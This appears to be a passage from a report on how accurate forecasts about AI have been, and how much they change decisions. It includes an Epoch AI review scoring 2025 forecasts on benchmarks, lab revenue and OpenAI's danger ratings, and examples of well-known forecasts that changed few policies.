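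Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend program. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which favours these programs.

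The organisers also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-term record was little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people and found that forecasters did much better on AI in 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last column scores each median forecast against a prediction of no change, where 1 is perfect.

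| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
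| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although predicting no change is an easy baseline to beat when scores are rising fast. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

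They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were. They gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI stopped rating it. Someone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

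People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 participants, although her 2020 model had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her result is a reason to take her one-year forecasts seriously, but it can't validate a model that forecasts decades ahead.

Of the AI forecasts in the first table, scaling laws and METR's trend have the best records, and they are the only two that extrapolated measurements. The 47 percent estimate has a much worse record, but it reached at least as many governments. Only the weather forecasters gained most of their authority from a long series of published scores.

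### Famous forecasts that changed few decisions

A forecast can dominate a debate without affecting what people do. Millions of people bought *The Limits to Growth*, but no government adopted its advice to stop economic growth. Many people at Open Philanthropy accepted Cotra's median forecast, but few of the organization's grants seem to have depended on it.

Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. Suppose a minister is told that the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack within two years is 20 percent, and has to decide whether to spend $1 billion on defences. The spending may be well worth it if it would reduce the chance to 5 percent, but if it would reduce the chance only to 19 percent, the money could probably do more good elsewhere. The forecast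 doesn't show how much the spending would reduce the chance.

Report 9 did compare the results of different policies, which may be one reason it influenced the British government so quickly. Michael Story, a forecaster who worked in Downing Street, recalled that the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings had found forecasts less useful than explanations of how the virus would spread. Downing Street later closed the forecasting operation it had set up.

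These examples are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often forecasts change decisions. Officials may use a forecast privately without citing it, or cite one to justify a decision they have already made. President Obama's economic advisers, for example, might well have recommended training for displaced workers even without the 47 percent study.

Far fewer people have heard of the compute threshold than of AI 2027, but the threshold determines which new systems developers have to report on in California.
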